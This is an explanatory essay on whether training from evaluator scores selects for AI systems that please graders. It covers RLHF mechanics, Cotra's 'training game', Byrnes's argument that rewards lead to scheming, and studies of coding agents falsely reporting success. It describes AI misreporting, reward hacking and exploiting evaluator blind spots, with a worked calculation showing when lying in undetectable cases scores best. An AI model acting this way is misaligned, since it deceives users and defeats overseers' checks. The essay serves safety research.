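# Can any evaluator-based training signal avoid selecting for evaluator-pleasing?

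## How feedback training works, and three meanings of pleasing the evaluator

In AI training, evaluator-pleasing means producing what an evaluator will approve of when that differs from what would help the user. The problem arises for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because developers train them partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to produce more of the kinds that score well. The evaluator may be a human rater, a second AI model or a program that runs automatic tests. Any of these can make mistakes, and an output that benefits from a mistake can score well just as a good answer can.

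Developers can and do improve their evaluators. Some AI safety researchers argue that this doesn't stop training from selecting for evaluator-pleasing, because training still favors whatever the improved evaluator approves of. Critics reply that a good enough evaluator would approve only of what developers actually want, or that models don't come to care about approval merely because they were trained on it. Judging between these views requires understanding how a score changes a model and distinguishing the several meanings of "pleasing the evaluator".

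### The training loop

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Feedback training starts from a model that can already answer questions in a sensible format. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the loop, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out, runs like this:

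1. The training program picks a prompt, such as a question or a coding task.
2. The model writes one or more outputs. Generation involves chance, so several outputs to one prompt will differ.
3. The evaluator gives each output a score, usually a single number.
4. An algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that outputs with good scores become more likely and outputs with poor scores less likely.

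Training repeats this over thousands or millions of batches of prompts. Researchers call the model, regarded as a rule for choosing outputs, the *policy*.

Step 4 has a simple formula at its core. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an output, $\theta$ for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to $y$ after $x$. The basic policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(R(x,y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

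- $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights.
- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
- $R(x,y)$ is the evaluator's score for this output.
- $b$ is a baseline, often the average score of the outputs to the same prompt.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make this output more likely.

The last term supplies a direction, and the bracket determines whether the update moves forwards or backwards along it and how far. Suppose four outputs to one prompt score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.8, so the update pushes the first three up a little (by 0.1 each, in units of the bracket) and the last one down harder (by 0.3). If the other three had scored 0.1, the update would have pushed the output with 0.5 up, because the bracket depends on how an output's score compares with the average.

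The formula comes from maximizing the expected score, which for a given prompt is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, this equals the average of $R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own outputs, so the program can estimate it by sampling. Subtracting the baseline leaves that average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

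The update depends on the evaluator's score $R$ but not on the reasons for it. Suppose two evaluators both give an output 0.9, one because the code works and the other because the explanation sounds confident. If they also give the rival outputs the same scores, the updates are identical. Let $H(x,y)$ be helpfulness, meaning how far the output serves the person as they would judge it if fully informed. $H$ affects the weights only to the extent that $R$ tracks it.

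Lambert notes that several common algorithms apply one output's result to every token in it. If the whole output scores well, a sound edit to a program and a false sentence about that edit both become more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, instead assigns credit token by token, using a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. But that network learns from the same scores, so it divides credit more finely without adding any information about what helps.

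Many training runs also include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. With that penalty at strength $\beta$, the best possible policy $\pi_\star$, which Lambert derives, gives any two outputs $y$ and $y'$ these odds:

$$\frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)} \; e^{\,(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Training takes the odds that the starting model gave and multiplies them by a factor that grows with the score gap, and a larger $\beta$ brings that factor closer to one. The penalty therefore limits how far a high-scoring output can climb, and it does so without regard to whether the output deserved its score. Developers have leaned on it less as they have moved from human preferences to automatically checkable tasks, Lambert reports, and some leave it out.

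The policy learns from its own outputs, so a trick it never tries gets no reward, however well it would have scored. Training pushes the policy toward higher scores from wherever it starts, and may stop well short of the highest-scoring behavior.

### Where the scores come from

People cannot score outputs fast enough for a loop of this size, so the usual solution is a *reward model*, which is trained on human judgments to predict the score a person would give. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues for this approach on the grounds that people find many kinds of work easier to judge than to do, and that they need not look at every output once a model has learned their judgments.

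The standard recipe starts from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number $r$, and fit it so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

matches the choices that raters made. Only the difference between the two numbers matters here; adding ten to every score would change no prediction. The rater may have preferred an answer because it was correct or because it was long and sure of itself, and the data hold the same choice in both cases. Meta's Llama 2 kept slightly more, by also using how strongly raters preferred one answer. Its successor dropped the extra term because the gains had shrunk. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the policy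 from the pairs themselves, which again carry only which output won.

Developers also use language models as judges, sometimes with a rubric, a checklist of criteria for the specific prompt. With one influential judging prompt, the model writes a short explanation, then chooses one of two answers or declares a tie. If developers turn that verdict into a training label, the label leaves out the explanation.

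Test suites are evaluators too. For coding and mathematics, developers often score an output by running it against tests or checking the final answer, and the score is typically 1 or 0. Flattery is certainly less likely to raise a test score than a rater's score, but both scores serve as $R(x,y)$ in the update formula, and both stand in for what the person wanted. A program can therefore pass its tests without doing what its user wanted.

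### A bug that stays broken

One example will serve throughout. A user asks an assistant to fix a program that crashes when it starts. The assistant edits the code, and the program still crashes. It can now admit this, describing what it changed and what it has ruled out, or it can report that the program starts normally. The edit is the same either way. The honest report helps the user more, because it tells them to keep looking. Which report scores higher depends on the evaluator, and an evaluator that reads the report without starting the program may well prefer the good news. (The next section puts numbers on this.)

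Things like this happen in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose database was missing tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only when challenged, and found that the code threw away every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

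Yang and colleagues then checked 435 work reports against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They present this figure as describing only their sample, which comes from developers who chose to log their sessions in public code repositories. They do not show that training caused the false claims, but they say that an evaluator that credits stated success rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on its scores may reinforce the habit of making such claims.

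The tests passed in several of their cases. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another tested a plugin against a mock version of the software it had to work with, saw the test finish in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. If those tests had been the evaluator in a training run, both outputs would have received the maximum score.

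### Three senses of evaluator-pleasing

An output, a policy and a model's motives can each be evaluator-pleasing, and people slide between these without noticing.

Pleasing the evaluator can mean that a single output is **overscored**, or scores above its worth. Scores are meaningful only in comparison, so more precisely, $R(x,y) > R(x,y')$ although $H(x,y) < H(x,y')$, where $y'$ is another output the assistant could have given. The false success report is overscored whenever the evaluator ranks it above the honest one.

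This description fits even if the assistant made an honest mistake. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that its edit cured the crash, and says so. The evaluator is impressed and the score is too high, though nothing in the assistant was aimed at the evaluator. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, separates such mistakes from deception. Its judge counts a false coding report as deception only if the record shows that the agent was aware of a failure, of unfinished work or of a check it had skipped. Code that fails a hidden test is not enough. The training update does not make this distinction, and reinforces a mistaken report and a lying one equally if they get the same score.

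**A policy that tracks the evaluator.** In this sense, pleasing the evaluator means predicting what a particular evaluator will approve of and adapting to it. We can test for this by changing the evaluator and checking whether the policy's behavior changes. An assistant that reports success to graders who only read its report, but admits failure to graders who will run the program, is tracking the evaluator. An assistant that ends every report with "everything now works" is not, because it does so for every grader, though the habit may have scored well in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) bases its definition on this test, calling a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader prefers. A model can meet this definition without mentioning the grader.

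**A model that wants approval.** In this sense, pleasing the evaluator is the model's goal. Wanting need not involve feelings, and here it means that the model picks approval over doing the task well when it cannot have both. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. An assistant of this kind would choose a broken program with a good score over a repaired one with a bad score. Turner doubts that training generally produces such agents, arguing that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it.

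A policy can track the evaluator without wanting approval. If the assistant has a long-term aim of its own and expects low scores to lead its developers to retrain or replace it, it will tailor its reports to each grader. It will value the scores only as a means, as a student may write what the examiner likes in order to become a doctor. In training it may even pass Turner's test for a reward optimizer. To distinguish it from a policy that values scores for their own sake, one would have to offer the choice when a good score would not help its long-term aim, and see whether it still tries to score well.

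An assistant can also want approval without producing any overscored outputs. If the evaluator always starts the program, an assistant that cares only about its score will report the crash.

### Two questions in one

Whether any evaluator-based training signal can avoid selecting for evaluator-pleasing is therefore two questions. The first is whether the output that maximizes the score $R$ also maximizes helpfulness $H$. The answer depends on the evaluator and the outputs, so in principle one could find it without knowing anything about the model's internals, much as Yang and colleagues compared reports with records. The second question is what motives a model that scores well has learned.

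The update formula deals directly with scores but constrains motives much less, because it raises the probability of an output by changing whatever weights produce it, and many different internal arrangements could produce the same output. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts the arrangements that training would favor into families. Some models would seek reward, or the influence over later behavior that comes with being selected. Schemers would seek that influence as a means to other goals. The rest would have a patchwork of narrower aims. The related post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives hardcoding the test cases and flattering the user as possible examples of these aims, and adds that the best-scoring versions of all these models would behave the same way in training.

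The scoring rule alone does not reveal a trained policy's motives. Leike and colleagues come close to inferring motives from it when they list, among the advantages of a separate reward model, that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for, and so whether its intentions match the user's. This assumes that the trained policy aims at what the reward function measures, which Turner disputes. An evaluator that always starts the program can make the honest report score higher throughout training. But what the assistant will write when nobody is going to start the program depends on its motives, which we can't determine from those scores.

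## The argument that a better evaluator only moves the target

An evaluator that reads the assistant's report without starting the program may reward it for saying that the crash is fixed when it isn't. Developers can solve this by having the evaluator start the program, and they make repairs like this all the time. Some researchers think that every such repair leaves other mistakes in place, and that a capable model will learn to exploit the ones that remain. Their argument runs like this:

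1. Training makes an output more likely when it scores better than the alternatives, whatever the reason for its score.
2. Any evaluator that developers can actually build will overscore some outputs, so in some situations a less helpful output beats a more helpful one.
3. Improving the evaluator makes these situations rarer or replaces them with others, but some always remain.
4. A policy that exploits the evaluator in these situations and helps everywhere else therefore scores higher than a policy that always helps.
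5. A capable model can recognize at least some of these situations.
6. Training will therefore push a capable model toward exploiting them.

The first four steps are about scores, and anyone who grants that no real evaluator is perfect will find them hard to reject. Most of the disagreement is about the last two, which concern what models can recognize and what training actually produces.

### Cotra's training game

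Ajeya Cotra (2022) gave the argument its best-known form in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, from writing software to giving business advice, and rewards it according to human judgments and automatic measures of performance. Alex becomes able to do scientific research on its own. To see what would follow, Cotra assumes that the company is racing to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic safety measures, but she doesn't claim that either assumption is true.

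Cotra thinks a model this capable would understand its own situation well, including that it is a machine learning model, how its developers train it, and what its raters believe and get wrong. She compares it to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading. Such a model can work out what its raters will reward and do that, even when it knows they meant something else. Cotra calls this playing the training game. In one of her examples, the Catholic Church trains a version of Alex in the 1400s, and Alex gets more reward for the Church's account of the solar system than for the true one.

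When she writes that Alex is "incentivized" to play the training game, she means that doing so would earn more reward than behaving in other ways. That leaves open whether training would find that behavior, though she believes it would. A reader asked why such a model should come to value reward at all. She replied that she was agnostic about that and was making a claim about behavior, that training would favor a strategy of working out what earns the most reward over one of always doing the nice thing. A model that wanted reward for its own sake might follow that strategy, and so might one that wanted paperclips in the very long run.

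In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra goes through the obvious ways to improve the feedback and asks what would still pay afterwards.

| Change to the training | What stops paying | What still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Better-informed raters who think for longer | Lies that these raters see through | Lies that even the best available raters believe |
| Prompts that ask for what a wise and ethical person would say | Some crude or careless answers | Sounding the way ordinary people imagine such a person |
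| A requirement to give arguments and evidence | False claims in fields with cheap, decisive checks, such as mathematics | Persuasive but bad arguments about policy or economics |
| More varied tasks and raters | Tricks that suit one kind of rater | Flattery, which works on almost everyone, and guessing who the rater is |
| Planted temptations, with a penalty for giving in | Offenses that might be traps | Offenses that the developers could not have staged |
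| Lower scores, after the fact, for bad behavior that comes to light | Offenses that may come to light | Offenses that never will |

She also considers a more elaborate version of the first change. Alex talks to third graders while sixth graders judge its honesty, then to sixth graders while ninth graders judge, and so on up. The hope is that Alex learns to be honest because someone better informed is always watching. She answers that Alex would know the sequence ends, and could treat every conversation as though the final group of judges were judging it.

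Cotra expects measures like these to fix most everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or carelessly deleted code. But she thinks they would only change the training game Alex plays. If even a few situations remain where Alex can tell that dishonesty would get more reward, its best strategy is to watch for them. If none remain, honesty only does as well as playing the training game.

### The broken program in numbers

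Suppose the assistant has failed to fix the program. Admitting this scores 0. A false report of success scores 1 if the evaluator misses it and −4 if the evaluator detects it. (These scores are only illustrative.) If the evaluator detects a false report with probability $d$, the average score for making one is

$$(1-d)\cdot 1 + d\cdot(-4) = 1 - 5d$$

This is positive when $d$, the chance of detection, is below 1/5, so false reporting then raises expected reward. More generally, if an undetected lie adds $g$ to the reward and a detected one subtracts $c$, lying raises expected reward when $d < g/(g+c)$.

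The table gives the average score per failed task under three evaluators. The first detects 10% of false reports on every kind of task. The second detects 99% on 95% of tasks and none on the other 5%, perhaps because those programs need hardware it doesn't have. The third detects 25% on every kind of task.

| Policy | 10% everywhere | 99% on most tasks, 0% on the rest | 25% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
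| Always admits failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always claims success | 0.50 | −3.70 | −0.25 |
| Claims success only where detection is impossible | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Under the evaluator that detects 10% of lies, blanket lying is the best policy. Replacing it with the one that detects 99% on most tasks heavily penalizes blanket lying. The best policy is still to lie, but only in the blind spot, for a gain of 0.05 per failed task.

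This is a big improvement for users, since the best-scoring policy now misleads them on 5% of failed tasks instead of all of them. To that extent, "only moves the target" understates the benefit of better evaluators. But the evaluator can't detect the remaining lies, so developers would see no sign of them in the training scores.

The evaluator with a 25% detection rate makes honesty best, although its rival's average rate is 94%. The lowest detection rate on any group of tasks that the policy can pick out determines whether honesty is best. A minimum of 20% on every task makes honesty at least as good as lying, and any higher minimum makes it strictly better.

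Raising the penalty lowers the threshold, to 5% at −19 and 1% at −99, but no penalty helps where detection is impossible. Large penalties are also dangerous when the evaluator makes false accusations. Suppose the assistant fixed the program and says so, but the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of such reports. With a penalty of −99, the true report scores $0.99 - 0.99 = 0$ on average, no better than claiming to have failed.

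*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) demonstrates this trade-off in training where an automatic detector flags suspected lies and sends them to careful, expensive labelers, who strongly prefer the truthful answer. When the detector misses a lie, the lie is labeled as the better answer. The detector caught about 68% of lies when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of truthful outputs, and about 91% when set to wrongly flag 1%. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, lied much more as the detector caught fewer lies. Without GRPO, lying rose only somewhat and stayed far lower, so the training method mattered as well as the detector.

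A policy benefits from the blind spot only if it can recognize it. A policy that can't tell which tasks the evaluator checks loses an average of 3.70 per lie. If a clue leads it to think a task is in the blind spot with probability $q$, lying scores $q - 3.95(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only when $q$ is above about 80%. Since just 5% of tasks are in the blind spot, a clue that strong would have to be about 75 times as common there as elsewhere.

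### Punishing lies and punishing detected lies

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI with brain-like learning algorithms might behave, makes a stronger claim than Cotra because his is about what the model will want. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025, last revised January 2026), he calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, not on the model's internal states. He says this describes almost every reward function in the literature on reinforcement learning and language models. With such a reward, he argues, punishing an AI for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught lying.

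The broken program shows why. When the evaluator penalizes a false report that it has detected, the penalty could teach either that false reports are bad or that detected false reports are bad. When it gives 1 to a false report that it missed, the score contradicts the first lesson but fits the second. Over many episodes, Byrnes says, training reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently. He therefore expects the AI to end up scheming, by which he means acting cooperative while looking for chances to do serious harm, whether or not it ever finds one.

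His claim is mostly about a kind of AI that nobody has built, one that learns by something like the brain's reinforcement learning. He extends it to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he didn't think was true of language models in 2025.

Developers might try to teach an AI a general dislike of rule-breaking by planting fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes recommends such tests as a check but doubts that they would change what the AI wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been punished harshly for several escape attempts. If a riot killed the guards, the front door stood open, and a bus outside was about to leave for a country that won't extradite him, nobody would expect the punishments to have cured him of wanting to leave. Byrnes also compares the AI to a person who likes good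 scones and buys a bad one. She still believes that good scones exist, and next time she looks more closely before buying. An AI that falls into a trap would likewise get better at recognizing traps.

Both analogies begin with someone who already wants the thing in question. The prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, whereas the AI has to acquire its desire to lie undetected, and on Byrnes's account it does so because earlier lies were rewarded. He thinks this is practically unavoidable, because nobody can catch every violation, including the borderline ones. So the analogies are good evidence that planted tests won't reliably remove the desire once it exists, but whether it will exist depends on how much undetected lying the AI did earlier.

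Planted tests can still remove the incentive. If they keep the assistant from ever being 80% sure that it is in the blind spot, honesty scores best, whatever the assistant would do if it were sure.

Another reply is that training may favor simple policies, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules except when nobody can tell". Byrnes answers that reinforcement learning already copes well with exceptions that affect the score. MuZero, a game-playing system, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. Simplicity might decide between two policies that fit the evidence equally well, he says, but here the AI has experienced that sneaky rule-breaking is rewarded. The Pac-Man comparison makes this argument look a little stronger than it is, because blue ghosts are easy to see and appear constantly, while an evaluator's blind spot may be neither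 obvious nor common.

Models already trained with human feedback don't seem to be plotting to escape, but Byrnes says this training is too weak a form of reinforcement learning to test his claim. Most of what language models can do comes from their earlier training on text, and developers limit how far the feedback can move the weights. The rewards also cover short tasks, which gives a model little reason to seek power over the long run. Byrnes is more worried about training on automatically checkable tasks, since models trained that way have often lied and cheated.

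### What Byrnes conceded

Several of Byrnes's changes came from an exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Byrnes had argued that sycophancy gradually becomes manipulation, and manipulation something like mind control, so training could lead a model step by step from minor offenses to terrible ones. He had also dismissed the hope, which he takes from Paul Christiano, of a reward function that gets smarter along with the agent, arguing that the AI assistants helping the evaluator would not be perfect.

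Shah replied that the helpful AIs need only be good enough that the AI in training can't systematically exploit them, which is a much easier standard to meet. He also objected that Byrnes was assuming the adversarial AI had perfect abilities while the helpful ones were flawed. Byrnes now accepts that good assistants might keep an AI of similar ability from sliding far down the slope, and no longer treats the slope as decisive.

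Byrnes had also argued that the assistants would themselves be schemers. Shah pointed out that developers could start from a human, who isn't scheming, and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes called this a valid answer to what he had written, though he doubts the plan for other reasons. He also moved his worry that training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-term desires into a footnote, after Shah said that it supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". In another correction, which he credits to Jeremy Gillen, he removed the suggestion that an AI too simple to form complicated preferences could not be dangerous.

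Byrnes kept the claim that an imperfectly supervised AI will still want to get away with things. The evaluator that detects 25% of false reports everywhere shows how this and Shah's point could both be true. Three out of four false reports still earn a score of 1, but the assistant can't predict which ones, so lying loses on average and training discourages it. An AI that reasons as Byrnes imagines might still learn that undetected lies are good and detected ones bad, and refrain only because it can't tell them apart in advance. Shah's lower bar is enough to make honesty the best-scoring behavior, but Byrnes is asking what the AI would do if it became sure that no one could catch it.

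### From the best score to what a model learns

On a trivial reading, the argument is that training selects whatever scores well. This is true of any evaluator, even a perfect one, and implies only that the top-scoring policy will include overscored outputs if any are available. The substantive reading is that real models trained by real methods will learn to recognize the evaluator's mistakes and behave differently where they occur. This reading depends on assumptions about exploration, capability and the strength of selection, and the blind-spot example can show how each assumption matters.

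Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant makes a false report on a failed task in the blind spot, where lying scores 1 and honesty scores 0. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of lying there, the average training update to that parameter is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 250 times smaller at $p = 0.001$. An assistant that almost never lies in the blind spot will therefore learn very slowly that lying there is rewarded, and only 5% of its failures fall in the blind spot. Byrnes and Cotra both expect capable models to avoid this delay. Byrnes thinks powerful reinforcement learners will use foresight to find a rewarding plan on the first try, without first having to discover it by chance. Cotra notes that a model may have read many papers about reinforcement learning before feedback training begins, and could adopt the strategy of maximizing reward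 almost at once.

Capability matters because exploiting the blind spot requires the assistant to treat blind-spot tasks differently from the rest. If one number controls its lying on all failed tasks, the average push is $-3.70\,p(1-p)$, so training reduces lying everywhere, including in the blind spot, where lying is rewarded. If it can adjust the two separately, lying rises in the blind spot and falls elsewhere. The evaluator and the scores are identical in both cases. Real networks presumably fall in between, with some weights that affect both kinds of task and some that distinguish them.

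When Cotra wrote, she thought models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. That is harder to claim now, because OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several frontier models have reasoned explicitly, without special prompting, about what the grader would reward. OpenAI adds that such reasoning is a poor systematic measure, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them.

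The strength of selection depends partly on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's odds of lying in the blind spot are 1 to 1,000. If lying there scores 1 point higher than not lying, the best possible policy for penalty strength $\beta$ multiplies those odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ they become 2.7 to 1,000, and the assistant hardly ever lies. With $\beta = 0.1$ they become about 22 to 1 in favor of lying. Training may never reach that policy, but the same blind spot can be nearly harmless or serious depending on the penalty.

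Training may also favor honesty for reasons other than reward, and selection for dishonesty would have to overcome that tendency. Perhaps honesty is simpler for a network to implement, or perhaps a model picks up an aversion to tricks early on, when its tricks are clumsy and raters catch them. Cotra doubts that such tendencies would survive if dishonesty kept earning substantially more reward, and says it is dangerous to bet on gradient descent failing in just the way that suits us. But she grants that a natural advantage for honesty might possibly win out if honesty earned almost as much. Better evaluators shrink the difference in reward. In the example, the best dishonest policy beats honesty by 0.50 per failed task under the weakest evaluator and by 0.05 under the one with the blind spot. So a better evaluator may leave the best-scoring policy dishonest while making training less likely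 to reach it.

Cotra has described evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model can, for example, recognize red objects, reward it for approaching them, and correctly predict that it will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple ones. They would do this repeatedly, in different domains. This is a very high standard for her critics, who don't need to know what a model will do instead to doubt that it will learn to track its evaluator's rare mistakes.

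Recent observations partly fit her view. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models hardcode test cases and downplay problems to score well, but this misbehavior is still somewhat incoherent. Rogero's (2026) report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models exploit their evaluators in more sophisticated ways, and that training reinforces this behavior when it succeeds. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit their evaluators more often.

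## What imperfect evaluators have been shown to reward

The case against evaluator-based training starts from the premise that every real evaluator overscores some outputs. The harm from training on those scores depends on how the errors change the ranking of whole policies and on how strongly training optimizes the score.

### When a score cannot mislead

The strictest standard of safety comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average score of a policy $\pi$ and $J_H(\pi)$ for its average helpfulness. The two measures are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

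$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_H(\pi) > J_H(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, raising the average score can never lower helpfulness, however training proceeds. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable score may not reflect some differences that matter.

One example has three policies, and the broken program can fill in the report with invented numbers. The evaluator in this example starts the program and ignores the report.

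| Policy | Helpfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program and says so | 10 | 1 |
| Fails and admits it | 4 | 0 |
| Fails and claims success | 0 | 0 |

With only these three policies, the score never ranks a less helpful policy above a more helpful one, though it gives honest failure and lying the same score. But when assistants combine the policies, the evaluator can rank a dishonest assistant above a more helpful, honest one. For example, an assistant that repairs 20% of programs and admits failure on the rest has a helpfulness of 5.2 and a score of 0.2, while one that repairs 30% and lies about the rest has a helpfulness of 3 and a score of 0.3.

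Language models always combine policies in this way, because they assign probabilities to outputs. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include some policy and every slight variation on it, two measures can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because that smaller set still contains some policy and every slight variation on it.

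The proof is short if a policy may choose at random between other policies at the start and then follow its choice throughout. Suppose score and helpfulness never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither is constant. They share a best policy and a worst one. Consider mixtures that play the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise, so that both measures rise steadily with $\lambda$. Any other policy matches the mixture at some $\lambda = a$ on score and at some $\lambda = b$ on helpfulness. If $a$ is less than $b$, the mixture halfway between them has a higher score than that policy but is less helpful, which contradicts the assumption. If $a$ is greater, the halfway mixture has a lower score but is more helpful, which is also a contradiction. So $a = b$ for every policy, and the two measures rank all policies the same way.

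This supports the claim that a real evaluator will always reverse some pair of policies, but it doesn't show how bad the reversal is or whether training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts reversals that nobody need worry about. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes would get a low score if it solved climate change, despite the great benefit, but it is very unlikely to stumble on a way to do that. They also prove that for any finite set of policies, there is always some unhackable score that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

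*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a looser definition, due to Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to what a developer would ask. The score must correlate with the true goal on the behavior of some reference policy, such as the model before feedback training. The score is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true goal than the reference policy. An evaluator with a small blind spot might well not be hackable by this definition, if training on its scores taught the assistant to repair many more programs than it lied about.

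### How far a score can be pushed

Measuring how much harm a hackable score does requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

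They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the weights alone, generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as they optimized harder. They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. With $d$ as its square root, these formulas fit the gold score:

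$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly losses offset them. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty strength from the training formula.) The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance it returns to zero, which is no better than the starting model. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with $n$ up to 60,000.

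The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$, and the gold score there rises from 1.4 to 1.8. These numbers are illustrative, but the proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, differed in the same way. A single value of $\alpha$ fit all of them under reinforcement learning, and larger proxies gave better gold scores, so the improvement must have come from a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped once the proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons.

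In this experiment, a better evaluator reduced and postponed the harm but didn't eliminate it, since the formula has a peak for any positive $\beta$. A developer who knows roughly where the peak lies can stop before it, but finding the peak requires some independent measure of true quality.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion but overoptimized no more, and both reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance from the starting model. This is mild evidence against the idea that a bigger policy automatically exploits its evaluator more. However, Cotra worries about models that can reason about how a grader works, and neither of these plausibly could. A penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao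 and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work has mostly extended the pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar degradation with Direct Preference Optimization and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fit the results well across proxy sizes, levels of noise in the preferences and optimization methods. If gains follow that quantity, which grows by only about 40% when the data grow 500-fold, collecting more labels of the same kind improves an evaluator slowly.

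Ordinary noise in the evaluator can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. When the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of any gain in the proxy score is, on average, a gain in the gold score. So either the proxies had systematic errors on the outputs that strong optimization finds, or their noise was not independent and normally distributed.

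*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a worse kind of evaluator error. It models the score as true helpfulness plus an error, $R = H + X$, where $X$ is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than any exponential decay would allow. Suppose that under the starting model the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that errors above 1,000 happen once in a million outputs. A policy that makes them happen once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by at least 1 point, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. A policy that instead makes errors above a million happen once in a million outputs also gains at least 1 point, with a KL divergence of about 0.00001.

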